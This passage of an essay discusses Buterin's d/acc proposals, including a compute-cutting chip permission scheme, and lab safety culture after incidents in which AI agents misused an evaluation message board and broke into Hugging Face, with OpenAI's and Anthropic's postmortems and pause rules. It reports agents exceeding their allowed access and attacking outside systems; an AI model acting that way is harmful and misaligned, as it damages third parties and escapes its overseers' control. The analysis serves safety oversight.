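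Accelerationists object that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will be protective. Chemists introduced CFCs as a safety improvement, and Astra can be used both to protect systems and to break into them. Accelerationists also worry that whoever sorts technologies into good and bad would hold a great deal of power. Buterin shares the worry about power, but in January 2025 he suggested an emergency measure that many accelerationists would hate. Large AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not favour particular companies.

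People who fear superintelligence object that Buterin's d/acc may do too little. Defenders have to fix every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. Air filters and secure software also do little against an AI that people have already put in charge of important systems. And if companies need the most advanced models for defence, they can describe almost any new model as defensive. Buterin's approach is most convincing where protection does not depend on advanced AI. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would save lives even if no one used AI to design a virus. The approach is less convincing against loss of control over AI, where Buterin also resorts to slowing everything down.

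### Habits as well as pace

Laboratories working at the same speed can respond very differently to a warning. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation in which agents were misusing the message board without needing another year, had they taken the signs more seriously. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Scientific American that letting an agent get as far as it did was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

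Honest self-examination also matters after an incident. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) credited OpenAI's report on the break-in with some good practical steps, but complained of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" about the company's decision-making and safety culture. He found the outside investigation far more revealing. This fits the evidence on debriefs, which draw on more than one source of information.

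Anthropic gave a better example of self-correction. In July it had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own words. Anthropic had hurried to disclose the break-ins, which was probably the right choice, since the victims needed to know quickly and it could revise its diagnosis later.

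Pace still affects how much people can reflect. The agents in the Hugging Face attack produced more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 580 hours, so even thoughtful staff could not have followed the attack as it happened. But they can decide beforehand what should happen when nobody has time to think. Before the break-in, work continued unless the staff on call found a reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's August rules, its teams are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
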